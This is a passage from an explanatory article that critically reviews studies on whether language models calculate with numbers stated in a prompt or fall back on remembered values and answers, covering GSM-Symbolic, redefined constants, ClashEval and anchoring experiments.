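| 7 billion | 31% | 25% | 38% | 23% |
| 14 billion | 27% | 16% | 34% | 18% |
| 32 billion | 32% | 20% | 33% | 20% |

Without written reasoning, most match rates were around 30%, though the smallest model reached 52% in Swahili. With reasoning, the match rate was below 25% for 27 of the 33 combinations of model and language. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised some answers but mostly recompute.

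The true rate at which old answers persist is probably lower than these figures, for several reasons. One is the scoring method, pass@10, which counts a match if any of ten attempts gives the old answer. If a model gives the old answer on a fraction p of its attempts, the chance of at least one match is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 30% when p is only 3.5%. A match rate of 30% could therefore mean that the model always repeats the old answer on three problems in ten, or that it gives the old answer about once in 29 attempts on every problem. The ten individual answers to each problem would distinguish these cases.

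Edits that left the correct answer unchanged also inflate the count, because the old answer is still right. To estimate how common these edits were, Liu and colleagues gave the original and edited problems to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model. It gave the same answer to both versions of 4% to 16% of problems, depending on the set, and of 10% of the English problems selected for the 32-billion model. If the 32-billion model solved all of that 10%, they account for half of its 20% match rate with reasoning. The rate among the remaining problems would then be (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 11%. Gemini may have memorised some of the answers, in which case fewer than 10% of the edits left the answer unchanged and this correction is too large.

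Japanese had the highest match rates with reasoning for all three models. It also had the highest or joint highest share of problems on which Gemini's answer stayed the same, at 15 or 16%. Part of the apparent memorisation in Japanese therefore probably comes from edits that did not change the answer.

After a small edit, a model can also give the original answer through an estimation error. If adding 1 to a number changes the correct answer from 54 to 56, a model that estimates without written reasoning may scatter its answers between 54 and 58. Ten attempts would often include 54 even if the model had memorised nothing. A simple check would be to count how often the model answers 58, which is just as far from 56. If 54 is no more common than 58, the 54s are probably estimation errors.

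The match rate is thus an upper bound on the share of these selected problems where the model still gave a memorised answer after the edit. It isn't an upper bound on how many of the original answers came from memory, because a model can recall the answer to the original problem and then calculate the answer to the edited one.

With no written reasoning, the 32-billion model solved 81% of Liu and colleagues' reworded English problems at least once in ten attempts. The original problems would probably also score below 100% on a second run, so the rewording may not explain all of the missing 19%. A problem that the model solves on one attempt in ten, on average, has a 65% chance of passing the selection and the same chance of passing again. Rerunning the originals would show how much of the 19% is due to chance.

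### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind measures only accuracy. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school mathematics problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, which produced 50 new versions of the original 100 problems, or 5,000 problems in all. They tested 25 models, giving each model eight worked examples before every problem and always choosing the most likely next token.

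For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the scores on the 50 new sets. Accuracy on the best and worst sets differed by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and by about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing only the names made less difference than changing only the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesised, based partly on tests with longer problems and irrelevant details, that language models of the time were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

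The variation between sets is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemma2-9B averaged about 79% on the new sets. If a model had a 79% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, chance alone would make the best and worst of 50 sets differ by about 18 points. Because Mirzadeh and colleagues always took the most likely token, the variation shows that models solve some versions of a problem and fail others. But a model that is right about 79% of the time for any reason could produce a 12-point gap.

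If each model were equally likely to fall on either side, independently of the others, a count of at least 21 out of 25 would occur about once in 2,200 tries. But the results aren't independent, because all the models answered the same hundred originals. If those happened to have slightly easier numbers than the new versions, nearly every model would do better on them, whether or not it had seen them before.

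### Testing whether the drop is real

Długosz and colleagues found that the original problems did have smaller numbers. They reran 20 of the 25 models, leaving out OpenAI's four and one they couldn't get to work. Average accuracy was lower on the new versions for 19 of the 20, but a drop in the average can happen by chance.

It would be a mistake to treat the 5,000 new problems as 5,000 independent pieces of evidence. Fifty versions of one story have a lot in common, and a story that is hard in one version is usually hard in the others. To allow for this, Długosz and colleagues used a mixed model, a type of statistical model that gives each story its own level of difficulty. In its fuller form it is

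log odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × variant + b₂ × size + u

The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 80% accuracy means odds of 4. "Variant" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version. "Size" is the rough digit count described earlier. The term u has a separate value for each of the 100 stories to account for that story's general difficulty, so b₁ measures whether new versions of a story are harder than its original.

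For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the odds ratio for new versions was 0.23 before the size term was added. If phi-2 had odds of 4 of answering a story correctly with the original numbers, its odds with new numbers would be 4 × 0.23 = 0.92, so its chance of being right would fall from 80% to 48%.

To see how far chance could explain such results, they used bootstrapping. They drew 100 stories at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and fitted the model again. They did this 2,000 times and counted how often the effect changed sign. If only a few stories cause a drop, many of the draws will leave them out, and the effect will often vanish or reverse. The p-value is twice the share of draws in which the effect had the less common sign. For gemma-2b it was 0.030, so the effect had the opposite sign in about 1.5% of the draws.

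The eight models with a significant drop all had p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. But among 20 models tested at that threshold, one will fall below it by chance on average, even if none is affected. After a standard correction for this, only phi-2's drop was still significant. Its average accuracy was 60% on the originals and 39.7% on the new versions.

The other 19 models may still have been affected, because a test with only 100 stories can easily miss a moderate drop. Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 7.1-point drop, for instance, wasn't statistically significant. The reproduction was also inexact. On the original problems, Długosz and colleagues measured accuracies that differed from the published ones by up to 22 points, perhaps because the developers had updated the models. The re-analysis does undermine the claim that the data show a general failure across models.

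### Larger numbers and different prompts

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep the numbers in a similar range, and judged that the range "does not increase significantly". But Długosz and colleagues found that the share of numbers below a given size is up to 12 percentage points lower in the new versions than in the originals. For phi-2, each additional digit in a problem multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.76, so five more digits would cut the odds by about three quarters.

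Adding the size term made the drop non-significant in four of the eight models, but it changed their odds ratios by very different amounts:

| Model | Odds ratio before | Odds ratio after | p before | p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.030 | 0.081 |
| gemma-7b-it | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.043 | 0.133 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.025 | 0.207 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.013 | 0.239 |

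An odds ratio of 1 would mean no drop. For Phi-3.5-mini, larger numbers seem to explain a good part of the effect. For gemma-2b, the ratio hardly changed, and the result lost significance mainly because it was already close to the threshold. It would be wrong to say that large numbers explain the drop in all four models. The digit count is also a crude measure of difficulty, because it ignores carrying, fractions and the kind of operation.

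The drop also depended on the prompt. Długosz and colleagues gave the eight affected models four other prompts. One reworded the worked examples, and another laid them out under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The remaining two asked for a short Python program, which the experimenters ran to get the answer. In five of the eight models, the drop was not significant under any of the four prompts.

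Sometimes this happened because the new prompt lowered scores on both the original problems and the new versions. Meta-Llama-3-8B scored 55% on the originals with the standard prompt but only 16% with the headings, and many of its answers were blank. With a score that low on the originals, it couldn't lose many more points on the new versions.

Phi-2 lost 20 points on the new versions with the standard prompt and 17 with the headings. When it wrote a program using the simpler of the two code prompts, it scored 63% on the originals and 66.6% on the new versions. Apparently, the model could set up the altered problems about as well as the originals but made mistakes when it had to do the arithmetic itself. Długosz and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

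These programs would also make a good changed-value test for single problems. A program for the falling ball might begin by setting g to 14, the changed value, or to 9.8, the remembered one. The computer calculates the answer from that line, so a reader can see there which value produced the answer. The result would apply only to the program, because the same model might use a different number when it answers in prose.

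### Small changes by software

Barker and colleagues wanted to know whether models still fail when the new numbers stay small. Their software used a symbolic version of each problem's calculation to produce altered versions of problems from GSM8K and two simpler collections, MAWPS and MultiArith. They started from problems that GPT-OSS, the strongest of their three models, had solved, and kept only the altered versions that passed strict automatic checks. For GSM8K, 732 of 1,885 passed.

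On these 732 problems, GPT-OSS scored 87.8%, DeepSeek-R1 80.6% and Gemma4 74.2%. Barker and colleagues report drops of 12, 19 and 26 points from 100%. But only GPT-OSS started at 100%, because the original problems were the ones it had solved. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma4 had failed some of the original problems.

From the published totals, we can estimate how many of the starting problems Gemma4 had solved. All three models answered the same 2,000 originals. GPT-OSS failed 115 of them, leaving 1,885 starting problems, and Gemma4 solved 1,627 of the 2,000. If Gemma4 solved none of the 115 that GPT-OSS failed, it solved 1,627 of the 1,885 starting problems, or 86.3%. If it solved all 115, it solved 1,512 of the 1,885, or 80.2%.

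| Model | Solved of the 1,885 starting problems | Solved of the 732 altered problems | Reported drop | Likely drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 100%, by selection | 87.8% | 12 points | 12 points or less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.9–88.0% | 80.6% | 19 points | 1–7 points |
| Gemma4 | 80.2–86.3% | 74.2% | 26 points | 6–12 points |

The last column assumes that the 732 problems are typical of the 1,885. If simple problems were more likely to pass the checks, the models probably did better on the originals than the column shows, and the real drops were larger. The figure for GPT-OSS is a maximum because, as with the reworded MGSM problems, a model that solved a set of problems once might not solve them all again.

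For the MAWPS problems, the same arithmetic shows that DeepSeek-R1 probably did better on the altered problems, although Barker and colleagues list a drop of 3.4 points. It solved at most 92.2% of the starting problems and 96.6% of the altered ones. The checks may have removed harder problems, or more of the model's original answers may have been cut off or unreadable, a risk that Barker and colleagues mention. The new numbers themselves are unlikely to have made the problems easier. All three models also took less than half as long per problem on the altered sets, which suggests that the problems or the running conditions differed in other ways.

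Even an accurate drop wouldn't show which numbers the models used. For that, the tester needs the wrong answers. In one of the original problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, 72 in all. The altered version has 30 friends and "a fifth as many", so the correct total is 36. Since two values changed, there are several ways to mix old and new:

| Answer | Likely source |
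|---|---|
| 36 | Both new values |
| 45 | New 30, old "half as many" |
| 57.6 | Old 48, new "a fifth as many" |
| 72 | Both old values, or a memorised answer |
| 35 | New 30, with "a fifth as many" read as 5 clips |

An accuracy score counts the answers in the last four rows equally as errors. Barker and colleagues report how many answers were right, but not how often each wrong answer came up. If a model often answered 72, memorisation would be a likely explanation, while a model that answered 35 would have read the new numbers and misunderstood the phrase.

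### When the old method stops working

The edits so far leave the solution method intact, so a model that has memorised the method will pass. MATH-Perturb, published in 2025, tests for this with 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Each problem has a simple version, which the original method still solves, and a hard version, in which a small edit makes that method invalid. Accuracy was about 16 percentage points lower on the hard versions than on the originals for OpenAI's o1-mini, and about 13 points lower for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. MATH-Perturb describes a form of memorisation in which a model applies a learned method without checking that it still fits. However, the hard versions also require more difficult mathematics, which would lower accuracy even in a model that always checks.

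A single problem about the falling ball can test for this. Suppose the ball is dropped from a cliff 100 m high on the planet where g is 12, and the question asks how far it has fallen after 3 seconds. The answer is still 54 m. If the tester lowers the cliff to 40 m, the ball hits the ground after about 2.6 seconds, so the correct answer is 40 m. A model that applies the formula without checking whether the ball has landed will answer 54 m, but so will a model that has memorised the original answer. To distinguish the two, the tester can also change g to 14. The correct answer is still 40 m, but the formula now gives 63 m and the memorised answer is still 54 m.

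## Stated values against remembered values

Changing a number in a story problem, such as how many candies Ruby should share, rarely contradicts a fact the model learned in training, but changing a physical constant does. When a prompt sets g to 12 for the falling ball, an answer of 54 m indicates that the model used the stated value, while 44.1 m indicates that it used the remembered 9.8.

### The Redefine task

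An early version of this test came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Xudong Shen's Redefine task, one of 11 winners from 99 entries, has 1,244 questions like the one that redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. Each question has two answers, one for the new meaning and one for the usual meaning, so guessing scores 50%. People who checked a sample of the questions agreed with the intended answer every time.

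In every series of models the organisers tested, the smallest model scored above 50% and the largest scored lower than the smallest. In more than half of the series, the largest model was at or below 50%. *Inverse Scaling* attributes this to a strong prior, meaning that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. Most of these models had been trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions.

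The small models may have gotten some of their correct answers by repeating characters from the prompt. The correct answer to the π question, 4, is the first character of 462, so a model with this tendency could choose it without using the redefinition. Asking for twice π would avoid this problem, because neither 924 nor 6.28 appears in the prompt.

### Redefined constants and units

Stringli and colleagues built a harder version in 2025. They redefined 15 constants, including π and the speed of light, and 16 unit conversions, for example by giving a minute 100 seconds. They gave each constant one new value near the real one, one orders of magnitude away, and one that was unrealistic and often negative. In other prompts, they redefined one constant as another, such as π as Planck's constant.

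They also wrote questions at three levels of difficulty. The easiest usually asked for the first digit of the constant, the next for a simple calculation, and the hardest for several steps of reasoning. These are the answers for π, taking the Earth's radius as 6,371 km:

| Value of π | First digit | π × 3 | Earth's surface area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14159 (usual) | 3 | 9.42 | 510 million km² |
| 4.5 | 4 | 13.5 | 731 million km² |
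| 500 | 5 | 1,500 | 81,200 million km² |
| −10 | 1 | −30 | −1,620 million km² |

Another of the hardest questions was how much energy is equivalent to 8 grams of mass. E = mc² gives 4.2 × 10¹⁴ joules if the speed of light is redefined as 2.3 × 10⁸ m/s, and 7.2 × 10¹⁴ joules with the real speed.

The experimenters put these questions to 19 models, first without any redefinition and then with it. They counted a reply as correct if it followed the new value and as anchored if it gave the answer that was right before the redefinition. They counted all other replies, including arithmetic slips, blank replies and refusals, as "completely wrong", and then measured how many of these were refusals.

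Larger models gave the old answer more often, mainly on the hardest questions. The table shows the number of constants, out of 15, for which the models gave the old answer when they wrote their own answers without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Right with no redefinition | Old answer after an unrealistic value | Old answer after a swap with a very different constant |
|---|---|---|---|
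| Llama 8B | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 70B | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 405B | 11 | 4 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 8 | 8 | 11 |

On the simple calculations, the largest Llama model never gave the old answer after an unrealistic value, and gave it only once after a swap, compared with four times for the smallest. So the largest Llama model was better than the smallest at following an easy redefinition but worse at following a hard one.

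With only 15 constants, a gap at least as large as 3 against 8 would occur about one time in eight even if Llama 8B and Llama 405B had the same tendency to revert. A multiple-choice version gives stronger evidence. The three Llama models, from smallest to largest, chose the old answer for 3, 11 and 14 of the 15 swapped constants. But listing the old answer as an option may have made the models more likely to choose it.

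Ability also affects how often a model reverts, because it can only give the old answer if it can find it. Llama 405B solved three more of the original questions than Llama 8B, which could account for some of its five extra reversions after a swap. Oddly, Mistral Large gave the old answer to 11 swapped questions although it had solved only 8 questions in their ordinary form. The redefinition prompt therefore produced the ordinary answer on at least three questions where the ordinary prompt had not, which is a lot of variation in a set of 15.

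Refusals also complicate the comparison between model sizes. Averaged over all the question levels, they made up 56% of Llama 8B's completely wrong replies, 39% of Llama 70B's and 1% of Llama 405B's. A model that refuses to answer can't give the old answer, so some of the difference between sizes may arise because the larger models attempted the question more often. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced Llama 8B's refusals to 2% of its completely wrong replies.

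On the hardest questions and swaps, worked examples also produced the lowest rate of old answers in half of the 19 models. Asking for a chain of thought didn't help in the same way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking mode, which lets the model reason at length before it answers, made only a slight difference.

### Remembered constants and remembered answers

An anchored reply doesn't always show that the model used the old value of the constant. The Earth's surface area is a well-known fact, and a model can answer "510 million km²" from memory without using π. The test can't distinguish this from a calculation with the remembered value of π. A larger model probably knows more such facts, so it could revert more often for this reason alone.

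Other questions can lead a model to the old answer by a second method. One redefines √2 as 5 and asks for the diagonal of a square with sides of 5 units. A model that multiplies the side by √2 should answer 25, but one that uses Pythagoras' theorem gets √(25 + 25), or about 7.07, and may never treat √2 as a separate quantity.

Asking about invented objects solves the first problem. If the question is about a planet with a radius of 5,000 km, setting π to 4.5 gives a surface area of 450 million km², while the usual π gives 314 million. No such planet appears in an encyclopedia, so an answer of 314 million would be good evidence that the model calculated with the remembered π.

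### The same questions in late 2026

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested three recent models on the 1,244 Redefine questions. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. With the redefinitions removed, both GPT models used the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so the redefinitions caused the change in their answers.

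GPT-6 Astra failed only two or three questions, so the Redefine task no longer shows a weakness in the strongest models. DeepSeek's score of 63% is harder to interpret because each question has only two possible answers. DeepSeek may have followed 63% of the redefinitions and kept the usual meaning on the other 37%, or it may have followed only 26% and guessed on the rest, getting half of those right (26 + 74/2 = 63).

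Most of the questions redefine words and symbols, so these scores are limited evidence of performance on numerical questions. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score means it failed at most three numerical questions. DeepSeek failed about 460 questions overall, and the total doesn't show whether it scored above or below 63% on the numerical ones.

Even a perfect score on the numerical questions wouldn't show that a model can calculate with a stated value. To answer the π question, it only has to find the first digit of 462. To get 54 m for the ball, it has to calculate with 12 in a formula that nearly always had 9.8 in its training data. Stringli and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters, since the Llama models reverted much more on questions with several steps. But the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-6 Astra may do far better on such questions.

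### From slightly wrong to absurd

The redefinition tests include an instruction to adopt a new value. A model that answers from a document usually has no such instruction, and the document may be wrong. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) studied this situation in *ClashEval*, using more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They asked each question first without a document, to learn the model's remembered answer, and then with a document that contained the answer.

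They altered the documents by different amounts, multiplying drug doses, sports records and figures in the news by ten factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving years by up to a century. They also changed names to different degrees. Bob Green, for example, might become Rob Greene, the fictitious Bilgorn Grevalle or the comical Blob Lawnface.

When the model's remembered answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. The paper's summary table gives 30.4% for GPT-4o, exactly half of 60.8%, apparently because it also counts, with equal weight, cases in which only the document was right. These models are now old, so the pattern is more useful than the exact percentages.

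The models adopted the document's answer less often when the change was larger. They also adopted it less often when they had given their remembered answer a high probability. In the steepest case, adoption fell by 4.5 percentage points for each 10-point rise in that probability.

The evidence for an effect of error size is stronger than the evidence for an effect of confidence. Wu and colleagues changed the size of the error within the same question, so the question's subject can't explain the result. For confidence, they compared different questions on which the model happened to be more or less confident. Those questions may also differ in other ways, such as how famous the fact is.

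The rest of the prompt also affects which value a model uses. In one comparison, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 58% of cases when given a single document, but in 38% when the experimenters added four related documents. A result from altering a number in a short prompt may therefore not hold in a long one.

### Why one altered value is a poor test

One ClashEval question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation. The correct answer in the source was 30 mg, but GPT-4o remembered 20 mg.

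| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| No document | 20 mg |
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (unaltered) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

The model used some of the stated doses and not others, so a tester who tried only one dose could reach the wrong conclusion. The 12 mg result alone would suggest that the model ignores the document, and the 45 mg result alone would suggest that it copies whatever the document says.

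Distance from the remembered value doesn't fully explain the pattern. GPT-4o accepted 45 mg, which is 2.25 times its remembered 20 mg, but rejected 12 mg, which is closer at 0.6 times. With only one answer per dose, the difference may be chance, or the model may be more likely to accept a maximum dose above the remembered value than one below it. Repeated runs at more doses could show which.

The unaltered document is informative here because its value already differs from the one the model remembered. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document and 30 mg with it, so the 30 came from the document. A speed-skating question in the same set is less clear. GPT-4o remembered a record of 49.45 seconds, which was also the time in the unaltered document, so either source could have produced its answer of 49.45. This is the redundancy problem again. When the document was changed to 19.618 seconds,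 the model gave that time instead, which shows that the document could determine the answer but doesn't prove that it did so in the original run.

Some altered values produce answers that match neither the document nor the model's memory. GPT-4o answered 1975 from memory when asked what year a congressman became chairman of a committee. It answered 1965 when a document gave that year, did not use the year from a document that said 1899, and answered 1977 when the document said 1987. A test that sorts answers only into document or memory would misclassify 1977.

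For the ball, the tester should therefore try both plausible and implausible values of g, such as 12, 20 and 98, and report how often the model reaches the predicted target for each value.

### Numbers that a model reads and dismisses

A model can also detect that two numbers differ but treat the difference as unimportant. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) gave models factual claims containing numbers, along with evidence for checking them. They changed the number in the claim but not the evidence. For example, a true claim that a company's revenue was $5 million might be changed to $50 million, so the correct verdict changed from "true" to "false".

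The table shows how often two of the models called a claim false, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Claim | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original, true | 24% | 15% |
| Number replaced by a random one of the same length | 89% | 79% |
| Number raised by 10% and written in words | 86% | 57% |
| Percentage made negative | 33% | 25% |
| Digits hidden behind # signs | 20% | 11% |

The first row is necessary because GPT-5 called about a quarter of the true claims false even without any change to them. Making a percentage negative raised that share only to 33%, so the minus sign had little effect on its verdicts. The comparison is approximate because only 51 of the true claims contained a percentage that Aarnes and Setty could make negative.

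To find out why models made such mistakes, Aarnes and Setty read the reasoning written by two other models, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models often treated the minus sign as a misplaced hyphen. In another case, the amount was $330,000 in the claim and $300,000 in the evidence, and the reasoning described the difference as minor. If the written reasoning is accurate, these models had read the numbers but disregarded the differences.

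Adding examples of altered claims to the prompt made the models stricter, but it could also make them reject correct claims. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason before answering, the examples raised its rejection rate for claims with negative percentages from 59% to 88% and lowered its accuracy on the original true claims from 72% to 63%.

This experiment doesn't isolate remembered values, because both conflicting numbers are in the prompt. It does show that memory and failure to read aren't the only possible reasons a verdict stays the same when a number changes. The model may also apply a loose standard for what counts as a match.

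### Changing the law instead of the constant

Models remember formulas as well as values, and they may apply a formula where it doesn't hold, as with the ball that had already hit the ground.

*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) tests this with 328 problems in real physics. The problems have versions inside and outside the range where the standard formula works. Outside that range, the prompt may include no help, a warning that the standard formula doesn't apply, or the right formula. Models often used the standard formula anyway. Supplying the right one removed many of the errors, but the warning alone helped little.

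The difference between the warning and the formula helps diagnose errors. If a model uses the right formula when the prompt supplies it, it can override the familiar one, so its earlier error had another cause. It may not have known the right formula, or may not have recognised that the problem called for it. The same distinction applies to a changed-value test, because "g is 12 here" gives the model the value to use, while "g is not 9.8 here" only rules one out.

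Other experiments in 2026 made models work out invented laws. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) described a world where force is proportional to speed, F = mv, instead of acceleration, F = ma. The prompt listed 12 everyday observations, such as a block that moves at full speed the instant someone starts to pull it, but not the law itself. The model had to infer rules from these observations, restate the rules precisely, and then use them to make predictions.

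In that world an object falls at a constant speed, so doubling the time doubles the distance, whereas under ordinary gravity it quadruples the distance. A tester can therefore tell which law a model used from the ratio of two answers, without knowing what value the model used for g.

The law that a model writes down doesn't reliably show which relation it uses to produce its numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly put F = ma back into its rules in four of its five trials, but its predictions were still correct in three of those four. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 inferred suitable rules in all of their trials. None of the 45 numerical predictions across the three models combined the right direction with a ratio taken from ordinary physics.

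The result was different in a harder world, where every directly measurable quantity of motion, heat, rotation or orbits shrinks by 1% each second. None of the 15 trials passed. The models almost never predicted a change in the wrong direction, but they often calculated its size with relations from ordinary physics. Zhang ran only five trials per model, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the result shows why a tester should check the number as well as the direction of the change.

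In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models even less guidance. The models explored simulated worlds with altered physical laws, where they moved objects and built tools with no hint that anything was unusual. They identified the laws only partially and left some anomalies uninvestigated. If a model never notices that heavy objects fall more slowly in such a world, it will use ordinary physics because it has no competing information. Its failure to discover the new law doesn't show that it would reject the law if someone stated it.

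### When keeping the remembered value makes sense

If a prompt says that g is 12 on an invented planet, the model has no good reason to use 9.8. If it says that g is 12 on Earth, the number is probably a mistake, and a careful person might answer 44.1 m and point out the error. The final number alone doesn't show whether the model corrected the prompt's value or failed to use it.

Confidence should affect this decision. Suppose a reader is 99% sure of a remembered value, and 2% of documents misprint the value in question. For simplicity, suppose also that the particular number in the document is as likely to appear as a misprint as it is to be the true value if the reader's memory is wrong. When document and memory disagree, the odds that the document is right are then

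(0.01 × 0.98) : (0.99 × 0.02) = 0.0098 : 0.0198

The document has about a 33% chance of being right, so the reader should keep the remembered value. If the reader is only 80% sure of that value, the odds are 0.196 to 0.016 in the document's favor. The document then has about a 92% chance of being right, and the reader should switch to its value.

The size of the change matters because some numbers look more like mistakes than others. A g of 98 could easily be 9.8 with a lost decimal point. Broadly in line with this reasoning, ClashEval's models adopted fewer values when the change was large or their confidence was high. That doesn't mean they made the calculation or set the threshold in the right place. GPT-4o rejected the wrong doses of 3, 12 and 300 mg but replaced them with 20 mg, which was also wrong.

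A tester can separate correction from failure to read by keeping the number and changing the setting:

| Prompt | Ignores the stated value | Always uses it | Corrects false claims about Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On an invented planet, g is 12" | 44.1 m | 54 m | 54 m |
| "On Earth, g is 12" | 44.1 m | 54 m | 44.1 m |

The second prompt is needed to tell a model that corrects errors from one that always uses the stated value, and the first is needed to tell it from one that ignores the number. Varying the instructions can also help tell these models apart. In ClashEval, models used the document less when told to use reasonable judgement than when told to adhere to it strictly. Since the documents were the same, the models must have been able to use at least some of the numbers they rejected when told to use judgement.

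The wording of a redefinition can make correction more or less reasonable. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 30 short problems in logic and circuit design. One prompt described a NAND gate as giving 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is how an AND gate behaves. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the description and used the standard meaning. When another prompt defined AB as A + B, contrary to the usual notation, Claude followed it, while the GPT and Gemini models reverted to the usual meaning. The NAND prompt could be read as a factual error, while the other looks like a rule made up for the exercise. Thota and colleagues count the NAND reply as a failure if the task is to obey the prompt, but it would have helped a student who had made a mistake.

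Redefined constants have a similar ambiguity. One prompt from Stringli and colleagues redefines c as 10 m/s, followed by a question about how long light takes to travel 100 million km. If the prompt changes the speed of light itself, the answer is 10 billion seconds. If it only changes what the letter c stands for, light still travels at its usual speed and takes about 334 seconds. Wording the prompt as "In this imaginary universe, light travels at 10 m/s" would make 334 seconds clearly wrong.

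Sometimes the model never receives the new value, because many systems search a long document and give the model only a few passages from it. In tests on commercial contracts, Wu and Xiao found that the retrieved passages included the definition needed for a question only 29% to 44% of the time. If a manual sets g to 12 on its first page and the system retrieves only page 30, it is reasonable for the model to answer 44.1 m. Asking again may not reveal the problem. When definitions were withheld from made-up documents, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same wrong answer in all ten extra samples for 41% of its errors. Before counting an answer as a reversion to memory, a tester therefore has to check that the text given to the model included the stated value.

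## Irrelevant numbers and suggested answers

Most of the tests so far change a number that the answer should depend on. A test can also change a number that shouldn't matter, to see whether the answer changes with it. In the ball problem, if raising the moon's g from 6 to 8 changes the answer from 27 to 36 m, the model is using the moon's g.

An irrelevant number can also have a weaker effect called anchoring, in which an estimate shifts toward a number just seen, even when that number has nothing to do with the question. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in people in 1974. An anchor doesn't replace any value in a calculation, so the tester can predict which direction the answer will move but not its exact value.

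### Slot machines and fjords

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 100 questions. They chose questions whose answers the models were unlikely to know. A language model helped draft the questions, and people checked them.

Forty of the questions came with an irrelevant number. One prompt begins "The slot machine stopped on 114" and asks how many kilograms a pelican weighs. Each model answered each question 100 times with the extra sentence and 100 times without it. The other sixty questions had two steps. The model first judged, for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimated the number. Huang and colleagues ran each of these 100 times with a high anchor (the number in the first step) and 100 times with a low one.

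They measured the strength of anchoring on the two-step questions as

|median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

If the anchors were 2,500 and 500 fjords and the median answers were 1,400 and 1,000, the index would be 400/2,000 = 0.2. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. A question counted as anchored if the index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. For the irrelevant numbers, the answer had to change by more than 20% on average, and the difference again had to be significant.

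| Model | Two-step questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 33% | 5% |

Across both kinds of question, the share ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B to 61% for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. The two models that reason at length before answering had the lowest shares, but prompting a model to reflect did not reliably lower its share. When Huang and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to set a standard for its answer first, its share fell from 38% to 19% on the two-step questions but rose from 29% to 33% on the irrelevant-number questions. Qwen2.5-7B's share on the irrelevant-number questions also rose, from 35% to 50%.

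The two-step anchors aren't entirely irrelevant. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords seems to consider 2,500 a reasonable guess, and a model that doesn't know the answer may be right to move its estimate towards that number. A number from a slot machine gives no such information, so the right-hand column is better evidence of a fault.

That column also has a weakness, because the 20% criterion ignores the direction of the change. Suppose a model answers 5 kg half the time and 10 kg the other half, whatever the slot machine shows. Pairing its answers at random gives an average change of 38%, which meets the criterion. The significance test is meant to exclude such cases, but Huang and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest 15% of answers first, and an ordinary t-test on trimmed data understates the uncertainty. With bell-shaped data, it would flag about one unaffected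 question in five instead of one in twenty, so the figures for models with variable answers are probably too high. A model would also count as anchored if it gave lower weights after reading 114, or if it reacted to the extra sentence but not to the number in it.

### Replacing the number with an X

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, addressed the last two of these problems. They took 100 estimation questions from an existing collection of anchoring experiments and put a sentence about a slot machine's number before each one. In the control prompt, they replaced that number with a string of X's of the same token length. Any difference in results between the two prompts therefore comes from the number, not the sentence around it.

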